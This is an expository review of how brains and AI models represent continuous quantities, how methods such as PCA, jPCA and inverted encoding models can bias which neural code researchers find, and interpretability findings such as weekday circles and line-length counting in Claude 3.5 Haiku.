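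The researchers then stimulated the monkeys' brains with weak electric currents on randomly selected trials, at 50 sites in MT and 38 in dlPFC. The results qualitatively matched the network's predictions. When the direction of the dots differed from a site's preferred direction by 100°, stimulation in MT shifted the monkeys' answers to directions between the two. Stimulation in dlPFC produced two clusters of answers, one near the direction of the dots and one near the site's preferred direction, with almost no answers between them. The effect in dlPFC was also much greater when the larger reward lay in the site's preferred direction. In MT, the location of the reward made no detectable difference to the effect.

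The researchers tested whether the two areas differed only because the current was stronger, relative to the visual signal, in one of them. When they made the motion harder to see, stimulation had more influence in both areas, but answers still fell between the two directions for MT and at one or the other for dlPFC. In another control, they placed the ring instead of the dots in the part of the visual field that the MT neurons covered, and stimulation no longer shifted the answers systematically.

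The separation between the areas was not absolute. When the researchers removed the differences in reward, stimulation in MT occasionally produced all-or-nothing answers if the motion was more than 150° from the site's preferred direction. Earlier studies had reported the same. A readout that adds directions as vectors would be least reliable in this range, because two nearly opposite vectors of similar length almost cancel.

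The experiment used only two monkeys, and the areas differ in more than format, including their inputs and their connections to eye-movement circuits. Stimulating them therefore does not isolate the effect of format the way changing the format within one area would. But the network's predictions preceded the stimulation experiments and covered both the shape of the answers and the influence of reward. The decoding results alone gave no reason to expect either effect, because an experimenter could decode both motion and reward from both areas.

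## How measurement methods shape the code that is found

Decoding alone could not have shown that MT and dlPFC combine motion and reward differently. Several other common methods tend to produce evidence for one kind of code regardless of which kind is present.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Code it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | One unit's responses to a few chosen variables | A curve for each unit | Narrow tuning and specialised units |
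| Principal component analysis | The responses of all units | A few shared axes and the activity along them | A basis code |
| Counting axes | The variance along each axis | A number of dimensions | High-dimensional if the manifold is curved, low-dimensional if the task is simple |
| Inverted encoding model | Brain scans and a set of assumed tuning curves | Estimated responses of the assumed units | Whichever code the experimenter assumed |
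| Clustering test | Each unit's selectivity for several variables | Whether units form groups | Depends on the random baseline |
| Axis matching | Two populations' responses to the same stimuli | Whether individual units correspond | Neither |

### Tuning curves and the choice of cells

Experimenters who measure tuning curves choose which variables to change and which cells to keep, and both choices can make cells look more specialised than they are. Suppose every unit's response is a weighted sum of ten variables, with weights drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so no unit belongs to a special class. An experimenter counts a unit as selective for a variable if the absolute value of its weight for that variable exceeds some threshold, and discards units that are selective for none. The table gives the share of the remaining units that appear selective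 for exactly one variable.

| Variables tested | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 65% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 80% |

Testing fewer variables or using a stricter threshold makes the population look more specialised. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* warns that some apparently selective neurons may be mixed neurons tested on too few variables. It adds that many past studies of the parietal cortex presented the rare neurons with a clean receptive field as representative.

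The same review describes recordings from the parietal cortex of a tetraplegic patient that show how much the choice of variables matters. The patient imagined or attempted movements of the left or right hand or shoulder. Different groups of neurons represented the hand and the shoulder, but within each group, neurons had mixed responses to the side of the body and to whether the patient imagined or attempted the movement. An experimenter who had varied only the body part would have found two specialised groups and no mixing.

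How a cell is classified also depends on how the experimenter describes the variable. A place cell is selective for position, but an experimenter who treats distance east and distance north as separate variables would class the same cell as nonlinearly mixed. Some rules for choosing which units to analyze also exclude one of the two codes in advance. If a study keeps only units with a peak inside the tested range, it discards every unit whose response rises steadily along a coordinate, as the responses of Chang and Tsao's face cells do.

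### Waves from principal component analysis

Principal component analysis has nearly the opposite bias. Rotating activity space doesn't change its results, so they cannot show whether single units are narrowly tuned. For the 36-unit tiling code, the components are pairs of cosine and sine waves, although no unit responds that way.

These waves appear whenever the similarity between the population's responses to two values depends only on the difference between them. Let c(x − x′) be the similarity of the responses to x and x′, with c symmetric and x on a circle. A principal component is a pattern that keeps its shape when c averages it over all values. A cosine does so, because substituting u = x − x′ gives

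∫c(x − x′)cos(px′)dx′ = cos(px)∫c(u)cos(pu)du.

The remaining integral is a number, the variance along that component. The shape of the tuning curves changes these variances but not the waves.

If the variable runs along a line instead, as time does during a delay, the first two components are approximately cos πx and cos 2πx, where x goes from 0 to 1. Since cos 2πx = 2cos²πx − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. A population of time cells that fire one after another can therefore appear to follow an arch. An experimenter might interpret this as activity that moves away from a starting state, turns and comes back.

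Maxwell Shinn (2023) called such waves "phantom oscillations" and traced them to two common properties of recordings, smoothness and shifts in time. In their commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that researchers have long known of the equivalent result for images. Photographs are smooth, so their principal components look like Fourier waves, even if nothing in the scenes is periodic. Dyer and Kording conclude that any result of dimensionality reduction is compatible with many explanations.

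Accumulated random noise can produce an arch. Suppose a point takes random steps in a space with very many dimensions. Once the mean is subtracted, its principal components over time are cos πt, cos 2πt, cos 3πt and so on, and the kth accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first two account for 61% and 15%, so plotting them against each other gives a parabola that captures 76% of the variance. *The purposeful drunkard* raises this concern about AI models, because a transformer's layers also add successive updates to a running total. A smooth curve in a plot of activations from layer to layer may mean only that the updates were random.

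### Time shifts and rotations

Differences in timing can turn one signal into several components. Before large simultaneous recordings became common, researchers often pooled neurons from different sessions, so the same event might appear slightly earlier in some neurons than in others. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) works through a simplified case. Every neuron carries the same signal z(t), scaled by its own factor aᵢ and shifted by a small time τᵢ. Its response is

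aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t) + ½aᵢτᵢ²z″(t).

Without shifts, the population moves along a single axis. Shifts add components that resemble the signal's first and second derivatives. The paper reports this pattern in a working-memory task, where the second and third decision-related components looked like the derivatives of the first.

The extra components can hold a substantial share of the variance. If z is a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds and the shifts are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the first three components hold 90%, 9% and 1% of the variance. With a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds for the shifts, they hold 73%, 20% and 5%. A plot of the first two components is a loop, because the derivative is positive before the bump's peak and negative after it. Williams's *Time-warped Principal Components Analysis of Neural Data*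 describes the same problem when timing varies between trials, and proposes a method that estimates and removes the shifts.

The best-known dispute about such loops concerns the motor cortex. Mark Churchland and colleagues (2012) reported that its activity rotates during reaching movements, even when the movement itself isn't rhythmic. They reduced the population's activity to six principal components, X, and used a method called jPCA to fit the equation

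dX/dt = MX,

where M is a matrix with Mᵀ = −M. This condition makes the fitted motion a pure rotation, because the rate of change of |X|² is 2XᵀMX, which is then always zero. They found that activity rotated in the same direction in every condition, and argued that the motor cortex is better understood as a dynamical system that generates movement than as a set of neurons that represent movement parameters.

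Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed the averaged responses of 218 neurons in 108 of Churchland's conditions. They sorted the neurons by when their firing peaked and found that a wave of activity passed through the population in roughly the same order in every condition. They then split the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted each group's average activity on its own axis. This produced curves much like the published rotations without using jPCA.

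Lebedev and colleagues also simulated 218 neurons with bell-shaped responses over time, each peaking one millisecond after the last. The neurons had no directional tuning, and their response sizes varied at random from condition to condition. At first jPCA returned only noise, because by default it subtracts each neuron's average across conditions, and the simulated conditions were so similar that little remained. When the researchers started the sequence 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions, jPCA returned circular trajectories. It returned none when all the neurons peaked together. They concluded that a consistent order of peaks is enough to produce the rotations, and that the rotations therefore reveal little about how the motor cortex works.

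This criticism refutes the idea that a rotation is evidence of a particular mechanism. The rotations are still present, because neurons that peak in a fixed order move the population around a loop in activity space. The same activity can be described as single neurons tiling the duration of the movement or as the population rotating in a plane. The data can support one description over the other only if the proposed dynamics also predict something that the order of peaks does not, such as how activity should change after a disturbance.

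Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham (2017) generated random surrogate data with the same correlations across times, neurons and conditions as real motor cortex recordings. Rotational dynamics fitted the recordings better than the surrogates, so the rotations are not just a product of smooth, correlated responses. But the surrogates don't necessarily preserve the order in which neurons peak, so the result doesn't rule out Lebedev and colleagues' explanation.

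Averaging across trials can also produce misleading curves. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) introduces rotational component analysis, which searches for the plane in which activity circulates most consistently in one direction. The method recovered rotations better than jPCA did when the researchers fitted the plane to individual trials from the motor cortex of macaques and humans, so averaging is unlikely to have created the rotations. However, a sequence that recurs on every trial would also produce them. A method that searches for circulation will also find some in any finite recording, so its results need to be compared with suitable random data.

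### Counting dimensions

De and Chaudhuri derive a simple formula for the number of straight axes that a tiling code for a single variable occupies. If the tuning is Gaussian and σ is its width as a fraction of the variable's whole range, the number of axes that hold 95% of the variance is about

1.96/(√2πσ).

When the width is 1% of the range, the formula gives 44 axes. Widths this small are realistic, since a rodent's place cell can cover less than 1% of a large environment.

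Broad tuning doesn't remove the problem if units multiply their responses to several variables. Suppose the population needs only two axes for each variable, one with 80% of the variance and the other with 20%. If ten variables combine by multiplication, the shares multiply too. The largest share is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and the next ten are 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 2.7%, each. Capturing 90% of the variance takes 226 axes, although ten numbers specify every response. De and Chaudhuri stress that noise would raise the count further.

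The threshold also matters, since the 36-unit tiling code needs five axes for 80% of the variance but ten for 99%. A talk abstract listed by World Wide, an online directory of neuroscience seminars, distinguishes two reasons for reducing dimensions. The weak view is that a reduction is a convenient way to make sense of complicated data, while the strong view is that it brings researchers closer to how the circuit computes. The speaker argues that innocuous-looking analysis decisions can make either view appear true. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) takes its title from the same distinction.

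Simple experiments, by contrast, make the count too low. With eight stimuli, the average responses are eight points, which span at most seven axes once the experimenter subtracts their mean. A 36-unit tiling code with a tuning width of 10° has a participation ratio of 13.6 over all directions but only 7.0 over eight evenly spaced ones, and any narrower tuning would also give 7.0. The experiment could still distinguish this code from cosine tuning, which has a ratio of 2, but could not measure how high-dimensional it is.

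Averaging over trials lowers the count further, because it removes whatever varies between repetitions of the same condition. That includes noise, but also activity related to the animal's posture, alertness or unplanned movements.

Smooth responses impose a limit even without a small number of stimuli. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, proved that a measure of task complexity caps the participation ratio, and tested the theory on recordings from monkeys making reaches. A simplified version shows why. Let a trial last for a time T, and let c(u) be the similarity between the population's responses at moments separated by u, with c(0) = 1. The sum of the variances is then proportional to T, and the sum of their squares is proportional to T∫c(u)²du, so the participation ratio is approximately

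T²/(T∫c(u)²du) = T/∫c(u)²du.

If c is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the integral is 177 milliseconds. For a one-second trial, the ratio is about 6, whether the experimenter records a hundred neurons or a million. Each additional task variable, such as reach direction, contributes another factor, equal to the range the experiment covers divided by the distance over which responses stay similar.

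A low measured dimension may therefore mean that the brain compresses its activity into a few coordinates, or that the task is too simple to reveal more. The task is probably the limit if the measured dimension is close to the cap, but if it is far below, the brain is using fewer dimensions than smoothness alone requires. De and Chaudhuri suggest adding variables to a task and watching how fast the dimension grows, or comparing controlled tasks with natural stimuli and rest. The theory is more encouraging about the number of neurons. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Surya Ganguli, a senior author, says that researchers can predict how many neurons they need to record if they estimate the task's complexity and how the brain encodes it.

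Methods that estimate intrinsic dimension directly avoid counting straight axes, but they cannot distinguish a ring tiled by tuning curves from a ring that lies flat in a plane. They are therefore most useful alongside methods that do count straight axes.

### Inverted encoding models

Functional MRI adds a further difficulty because it measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons, rather than the activity of single neurons. Researchers have used inverted encoding models to extract something like tuning curves from these measurements.

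The experimenter begins by assuming a small set of "channels", which are hypothetical units, usually with bell-shaped tuning that resembles that of real visual neurons. For a known stimulus, the experimenter can calculate how each channel would respond. Let R be a table of these responses, with a row for each trial and a column for each channel, and let B be the measured voxel responses on the same trials. The model assumes that

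B = RW + noise,

where W holds the weight of each channel in each voxel. Ordinary least squares gives the estimate

Ŵ = (RᵀR)⁻¹RᵀB.

The experimenter then inverts the model. Given voxel responses B′ from new trials, the estimated channel responses are

R̂ = B′Ŵᵀ(ŴŴᵀ)⁻¹.

Researchers usually shift each trial's curve so that the stimulus lies at zero, then average the curves and plot the result, which peaks in the middle. They have compared these averaged curves between conditions to study attention and working memory.

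Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, proved that the data do not determine the curve's shape. Suppose another experimenter uses different channels, each a weighted sum of the originals, so that R becomes RP for some invertible matrix P. The new weights are

(PᵀRᵀRP)⁻¹PᵀRᵀB = P⁻¹(RᵀR)⁻¹(Pᵀ)⁻¹PᵀRᵀB = P⁻¹Ŵ.

Putting these weights into the inversion gives

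B′Ŵᵀ(Pᵀ)⁻¹[P⁻¹ŴŴᵀ(Pᵀ)⁻¹]⁻¹ = B′Ŵᵀ(ŴŴᵀ)⁻¹P = R̂P.

The recovered channel responses are transformed by the same matrix P as the assumed ones. The fit cannot show which set of channels is right, because both give the same predicted voxel responses, RP·P⁻¹Ŵ = RŴ. The predictions also match for stimuli that neither experimenter used to fit the model.

This ambiguity includes the choice between narrow and broad tuning. For example, seven evenly spaced channels might each have the response ((1 + cos(θ − θᵢ))/2)³, a bell-shaped curve that falls to half its peak 54° from the preferred direction. Expanding the cube gives a constant plus waves with one, two and three cycles per circle. Each channel is therefore a weighted sum of the same seven functions (the constant, and a cosine and a sine at each of the three frequencies), and an invertible matrix converts either set into the other. From the same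 scans, an experimenter will recover bell-shaped responses or waves, depending on which they assume.

Gardner and Liu demonstrated the problem with 100 simulated voxels, each containing a random mixture of neurons with single-peaked tuning to orientation. They simulated 27 presentations of each of eight orientations and analysed the data using channels that each had two peaks about 67° apart. The recovered curve had two peaks when there was little noise, although no simulated neuron did, and one peak when there was more. An experimenter who compared two conditions with different amounts of noise might wrongly conclude that the brain had changed its code. Liu and colleagues had already shown that noise also changes the width of the curve when the channels have a single peak, so a broader curve need not mean broader tuning in the neurons.

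Thomas Sprague and colleagues had argued in 2018 that the method assesses how a whole population represents a stimulus and was never meant to measure the tuning of single neurons. In 2019, Sprague, Geoffrey Boynton and John Serences replied to Gardner and Liu. They argued that every model requires choices, that a clearly specified model gives a unique result, and that the choice of channels is reasonable when it follows what physiologists know about the brain area. In their view, the results are arbitrary only in that changing the model changes them predictably.

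The reply justifies some uses of the method but not others. If an experimenter applies one set of weights to two conditions, choosing different channels changes the difference between their channel responses from R̂₁ − R̂₂ to (R̂₁ − R̂₂)P. The new difference is zero only if the original was zero, so the choice of channels can change the shape of the difference but not whether there is one. Many of the disputed claims concern shape, such as whether attention narrows a representation. Knowing the tuning of single neurons in advance doesn't solve this problem, because the recovered curve then reproduces what the experimenter already knew.

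As a fix, Gardner and Liu recommend reconstructing the stimulus instead of the channels. The experimenter uses the fitted model to calculate how probable the measured voxel responses would be for each possible orientation, then applies Bayes' rule to find how probable each orientation is given the responses. In their simulations, this produced a curve with a single peak at the true orientation, even with two-peaked or random channels. The curve's width measures how uncertain an observer of the voxels should be about the stimulus.

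Most of this success follows from the algebra. The calculation uses the predicted voxel responses, which are the same for every equivalent set of channels. The result can still depend somewhat on the choice of channels, because the noise model includes noise in the channels themselves, and noise that is equal across one set of channels is generally unequal across another. The repaired method measures what an observer could learn from the scans, but it does not show how neurons carry that information. For example, it cannot distinguish a tiling code from a rotated version with the same information.

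Researchers can still compare models that are not linear transformations of each other, because such models make different predictions. Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger (2009) compared six channels tuned to hue with four channels based on the opposition between cone signals, and found that the hue channels better fitted responses in visual area hV4.

Gardner and Liu compare the ambiguity to one in the study of colour vision. In colour-matching experiments, a person adjusts three coloured lights until their mixture looks the same as a test light. The results determine the sensitivities of the eye's three types of cone only up to a linear transformation, because they depend on which three lights the experimenter chose. When physiologists later recorded from primate cones, researchers therefore knew that the recorded sensitivity curves needed to agree with the colour-matching curves only after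 such a transformation. The curves did agree, and the recordings, not the matching experiments, identified the actual receptors.

### Tests that depend on the axes

Distinguishing codes with the same geometry requires a method whose result changes when activity space is rotated. Clustering tests like the one in the mouse survey are one example. If every unit responds to one of ten variables, the units' selectivity profiles lie along ten separate axes. After a random rotation, each new unit is a mixture of many old ones, and the ten groups merge into one.

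Choosing a baseline is difficult because some profiles will be close together by chance. David Raposo and colleagues (2014) measured the angles between each neuron's profile and those of its nearest neighbours, then compared them with the angles in a random cloud. They found no sign of groups in the parietal cortex of rats making decisions about sights and sounds. A round cloud is a poor baseline if one variable drives most neurons more strongly than the other variables do. In a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud five times as wide along one axis as along the other, half the profiles lie within 11° of the long axis, compared with 45° for a round cloud, so the small angles would look like clustering. Hirokawa's and Posani's teams avoided this problem by matching the cloud to the data.

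Data can differ from even a matched Gaussian baseline without containing separate groups. For example, if most of each neuron's weights are close to zero and a few are large, the profiles will concentrate near the axes but still vary continuously between them. A significant result therefore shows that the axes matter, but showing that the neurons come in types requires further evidence.

*Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy* looks for groups of neurons without choosing a list of variables. It constructs an "encoding manifold", in which each point is a neuron instead of a stimulus, and neurons that respond similarly to a large set of stimuli lie close together. In mice, neurons in the retina formed fairly distinct groups, while those in V1 formed more of a continuum. *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas* applies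 the approach to more visual areas. The V1 continuum and the significant clusters that Posani and colleagues found in V1 can both be true, because Posani and colleagues compared V1 with a Gaussian cloud, while the encoding manifold compares it with the retina. A population could be more clustered than the cloud but less clustered than the retina.

Clustering tests cannot by themselves distinguish a tiling code from cosine tuning. With evenly spaced preferred directions, neither code has groups.

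Researchers can also ask whether different brains use the same axes. Measures of representational geometry ignore the axes by design. Kriegeskorte and Wei consider this an advantage, since it allows researchers to compare individuals, species and models without deciding which units correspond. An axis-sensitive comparison instead pairs each unit in one population with the most similar unit in the other. The experimenter then rotates one population at random and repeats the pairing. If the match becomes worse, the populations shared axes to some degree as well as a geometry.

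Two populations of 36 units show how this test can separate the codes. If both have the same narrow tuning curves, every unit has a perfect match. Rotating one population into Fourier waves preserves its geometry, but no tuned unit then has a correlation above 0.66 with any wave. With 36 cosine-tuned units, any rotation produces more cosines, and each has a correlation of at least 0.996 with one of the originals, because the nearest preferred direction is at most 5° away. But a cosine code can also match poorly after rotation. If all its units preferred either 0° or 90°, a rotation could produce units that preferred 45°, whose best correlation would be 0.71. A fall in the match therefore doesn't prove tiling, and researchers need to combine this test with an estimate of how many axes the code occupies.

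Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams, Josh McDermott and Nancy Kanwisher used tests of this kind in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024). They found that brains consistently favoured certain axes for both sights and sounds, and so did artificial networks trained on natural images and sounds. The networks' axes partly matched the brain's, and comparisons sensitive to the axes were better at distinguishing competing models of sensory areas. This is stronger evidence that individual axes matter than a collection of striking neurons, because an arbitrary set of axes would not recur across brains and networks. In brain scans, however, the axes are voxels or statistical combinations of voxels, and may differ from the axes of the neurons within them.

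### Definitions and coordinates

At a conference in August 2026, Khosla, Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile apparently contradictory accounts of the neural code. They say the confusion arises not only from the lack of agreed definitions and the dependence on axes (see the background section), but also because some frameworks describe the tuning of single neurons while others describe the geometry of populations, and because many lack criteria that an experiment could test.

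For each framework, they propose a definition that could be applied to data, a statement of whether it depends on the choice of axes, and a measurable signature with a standard example. Grid cells show why the dependence on axes should be stated. The six shared coordinates of an idealised module survive any rotation of the axes, but its cells' compact firing fields may not. One researcher could therefore report a basis code and another a tiling code from the same recording, and both could be right.

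Other disagreements, such as the conflicting results from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats and mice, would remain even if researchers shared a vocabulary. Resolving that conflict would require recordings from the same area, in the same species, during both kinds of task.

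## How AI models represent continuous quantities

AI researchers can record every unit of a model on any input and change any activation, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But they still have to choose which variables to test, and principal component analysis still produces wave-shaped components from smooth data.

### Curves, weekdays and months

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each of these neurons responds most to curved edges at one orientation, and different neurons prefer different orientations. Together they cover the full range of orientations, much as neurons in V1 do.

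Some language model features look more like a basis code. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are neither independent (when cos θ is 1, sin θ must be 0) nor mutually exclusive (both are active at most angles). Rotating the axes doesn't help, because a circle looks the same after any rotation.

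To find such features, Engels and colleagues trained SAEs or used existing ones, grouped latents with similar directions, and reconstructed the model's activations from one group at a time. In both models, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did so for the months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. Their radius varied with the first component, which measured how strongly the feature was present, so the structure was closer to a cone. After intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they concluded that the circles were the fundamental unit of computation in questions that require adding days or months.

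A later study of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, complicates that conclusion. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as which month is six months after August. They found a circle of months at the word "August", but the circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the model combined the month with the offset. In between, the model added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 to February.

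Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying activations between prompts. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February", and activations from a question about months made it complete an unrelated sum with the expected number in over 60% of cases. The copied activations distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. The model could still represent the input on a circle of months, as the interventions by Engels and colleagues suggest, but it does not compute the answer by rotating around that circle.

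The sum itself has a periodic code. Linear probes, which are readouts fitted by the experimenter, recovered sine and cosine coordinates with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Like grid-cell modules with different spacings, these waves together distinguish numbers that any one of the shorter waves could not. All six repeat together every 100, which fits the model's error of occasionally producing 114 when the copied sum was 14.

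A model could also have a circular representation that it never uses in computation. *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* observes that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and proves that this symmetry shapes the geometry of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. The same kind of symmetry produced the sine and cosine components in the previous section.

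### One-dimensional features and linear representations

Many interpretability researchers had assumed that models represent features as directions, so an early version of the work on circles seemed to contradict them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah replied that the usual definition had combined two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly, and he considers this one much more important. A representation is linear in his sense if it meets two conditions:

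- **Composition as addition.** When two features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling.** When a feature is present more strongly, its vector becomes longer but keeps its direction.

The weekday circle can represent both a day and its intensity. If the vector for a day is (r cos θ, r sin θ), where θ identifies the day and r is the intensity, doubling r doubles the vector without changing the day. A straight line through the origin cannot represent both a value and its intensity this way. If the vector for a count of 40 is 40u, where u is a fixed direction, doubling its intensity gives 80u, which is the vector for a count of 80.

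Scaling requires each point on a manifold to lie on its own ray from the origin, so that different values have different directions. Addition requires the manifold not to interfere with other features. Otherwise, on a manifold representing days of the week, adding another feature could move a point from Tuesday towards Wednesday. Keeping the manifold nearly perpendicular to other features is enough to prevent this, although Olah notes that it isn't strictly necessary.

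Each ray can also count as a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, so a manifold is equivalent to an infinite family of such features. Olah suggests continuity as a reason to prefer the manifold description. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle describes that intermediate position, which seven separate weekday features would miss. Engels and colleagues report that the weekday circle in Mistral 7B does represent time as continuous.

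### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) is the most detailed study of a continuous quantity in a language model. It investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, places line breaks when it continues text with a fixed line width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only tokens, which are chunks of text such as words or parts of words. To break a line in the right place, the model has to count the characters since the last break, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

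The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, do most of the counting. Gurnee and colleagues found that heads affected the character count four times as much as MLPs did. In the first layer, each counting head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Since a token averages about four characters, the head's output can approximate the count. For example, if a head attends only to the line break for 4 tokens and can then spread its attention over up to 8 more, its estimate would range from about 4 × 4 = 16 characters to (4 + 8) × 4 = 48, with a correction when recent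 tokens are unusually long or short.

One such head is useful over only part of the line, so several heads cover different parts. Each head in the first layer moves the activation along nearly a straight line. Because these lines differ in direction and different heads dominate at different counts, the sum of their outputs follows a curve. Five heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variance in the count, and 11 heads across the first two layers explain 97%.

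The researchers averaged the residual stream in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie on a twisted curve that resembles a helix in its first three principal components. The curve is intrinsically one-dimensional, but it takes six axes to capture 95% of the variance. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. From the probe alone, an experimenter might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

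The representation of the character count also looks like a tiling code. Gurnee and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, with 10 million latents. Ten of these latents, which they compare to place cells, had smooth tuning curves for the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two latents were active at once. Latents that peaked at higher counts had wider ranges, as do time cells that peak at longer delays. Rebuilding the activations from just these ten latents reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

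### Comparing the count with the line width

The model also has a curve for the line width, which it stores at the line breaks. To find how much space remains, it compares a point on one curve with a point on the other. Attention can do this because a head computes a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from each earlier token, and attends more to an earlier token when the dot product of its key and the query is large.

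A simplified version with one sine and cosine pair shows how the comparison works. Let the key for a line width k be (cos ωk, sin ωk), where ω sets how fast the curve turns. Suppose the head rotates the vector for the count i by an angle ωε to make the query (cos ω(i + ε), sin ω(i + ε)). The dot product is

cos ωk cos ω(i + ε) + sin ωk sin ω(i + ε) = cos ω(k − i − ε),

which is largest when k − i = ε, so when exactly ε characters remain. With ε = 5, the head attends most to the line break at a count of 45 if the width is 50, and at 95 if the width is 100. No separate mechanism is needed for each width.

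Placing the counts on a straight line would not allow this. The dot product would be proportional to the count times the width (i × k), which is 2,250 for a count of 45 and a width of 50, but 6,000 for a count of 60 and a width of 100, even though the second line has 40 characters left and the first has only 5. Comparing two angles requires multiplying their coordinates, as shown in the section on the mathematics, and attention does this multiplication.

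Measurements by Gurnee and colleagues fit this account. In the residual stream, vectors for the count and the width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After passing through the query and key weights of one of these "boundary heads", they had similarities close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. The weights of a randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such structure.

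A single boundary head can't identify every distance from the end of the line, because its output can be the same at two distances. The first head the researchers examined couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and each one's output changes most over a different part of the range. Each head's output is again nearly one-dimensional, but the sum of the outputs traces a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances.

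Near its end, the model represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. Their vectors add, as Olah's first condition requires, and a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors come from the model's uncertainty about which word comes next.

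### Testing the account

A curve in the averages could be a by-product that the model doesn't use, so the researchers tested this by removing the subspace that contains the count. The model's predictions became much worse where a line break was due, but barely changed elsewhere. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect.

They also changed the apparent count directly. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters, the width was 50, and the next word was "aluminum", which did not fit. The researchers replaced the activation a with

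a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average activation at a count of c. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation, in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution worked for the two-dimensional representation of the remaining space.

The researchers also ran a test using what they call a visual illusion. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. Putting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one, although it did not make the line longer. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most had only a moderate effect. The few that strongly reduced the probability of a line break were mostly associated with code, and many also changed where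 the heads attended. The researchers chose "@@" because of what they knew about the mechanism, so its effect is good evidence for the role of the heads.

These experiments show that the model uses the subspace. They are not evidence for the curve over the ten latents, because the latents' directions lie close to the curve and intervening on the subspace changes both.

### Why a crowded curve ripples

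The similarity between two points on the curve drops below zero as their counts move apart, then rises above zero again before falling. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing" and the corresponding bends in the curve "ripples".

They arise because the curve has too few dimensions. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to its neighbours' and perpendicular to those of all counts further away. If counts within about a dozen characters are neighbours, 150 counts form about 12 groups. These would need at least 12 perpendicular directions, but the curve has only about six.

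The effect is easiest to calculate on a circle. Let d be the angle between two points. If their ideal similarity is a very narrow peak at d = 0, its Fourier series contains many frequencies of almost equal strength. Five dimensions have room for a constant and two sine and cosine pairs, so the best approximation is

(1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d)/5.

| Angle between the points | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
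|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The similarity between points on the circle has waves away from its peak because the high frequencies that would cancel them are missing. As a result, opposite points have a similarity of 0.20. Similarity is negative in other places, which would be impossible with non-negative firing rates but is possible in the residual stream because it can take negative values.

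Gurnee and colleagues also obtained ripples in a simulation with no Fourier series. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. In three dimensions, the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball, a shape that other researchers have found in models' representations of colours, dates and years. Liv Gorton had previously observed ripples among curve detectors in InceptionV1.

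The ripples here are better supported than a wavy curve seen only in a plot of principal components, which the previous section gave reasons to distrust. They also appear, without a projection onto a few components, in the similarities among the average activations, among the probes and among the latents' directions. The calculation also predicts that the ripples get stronger as the representation of each count becomes more sharply peaked, and both changes occurred over the first four layers.

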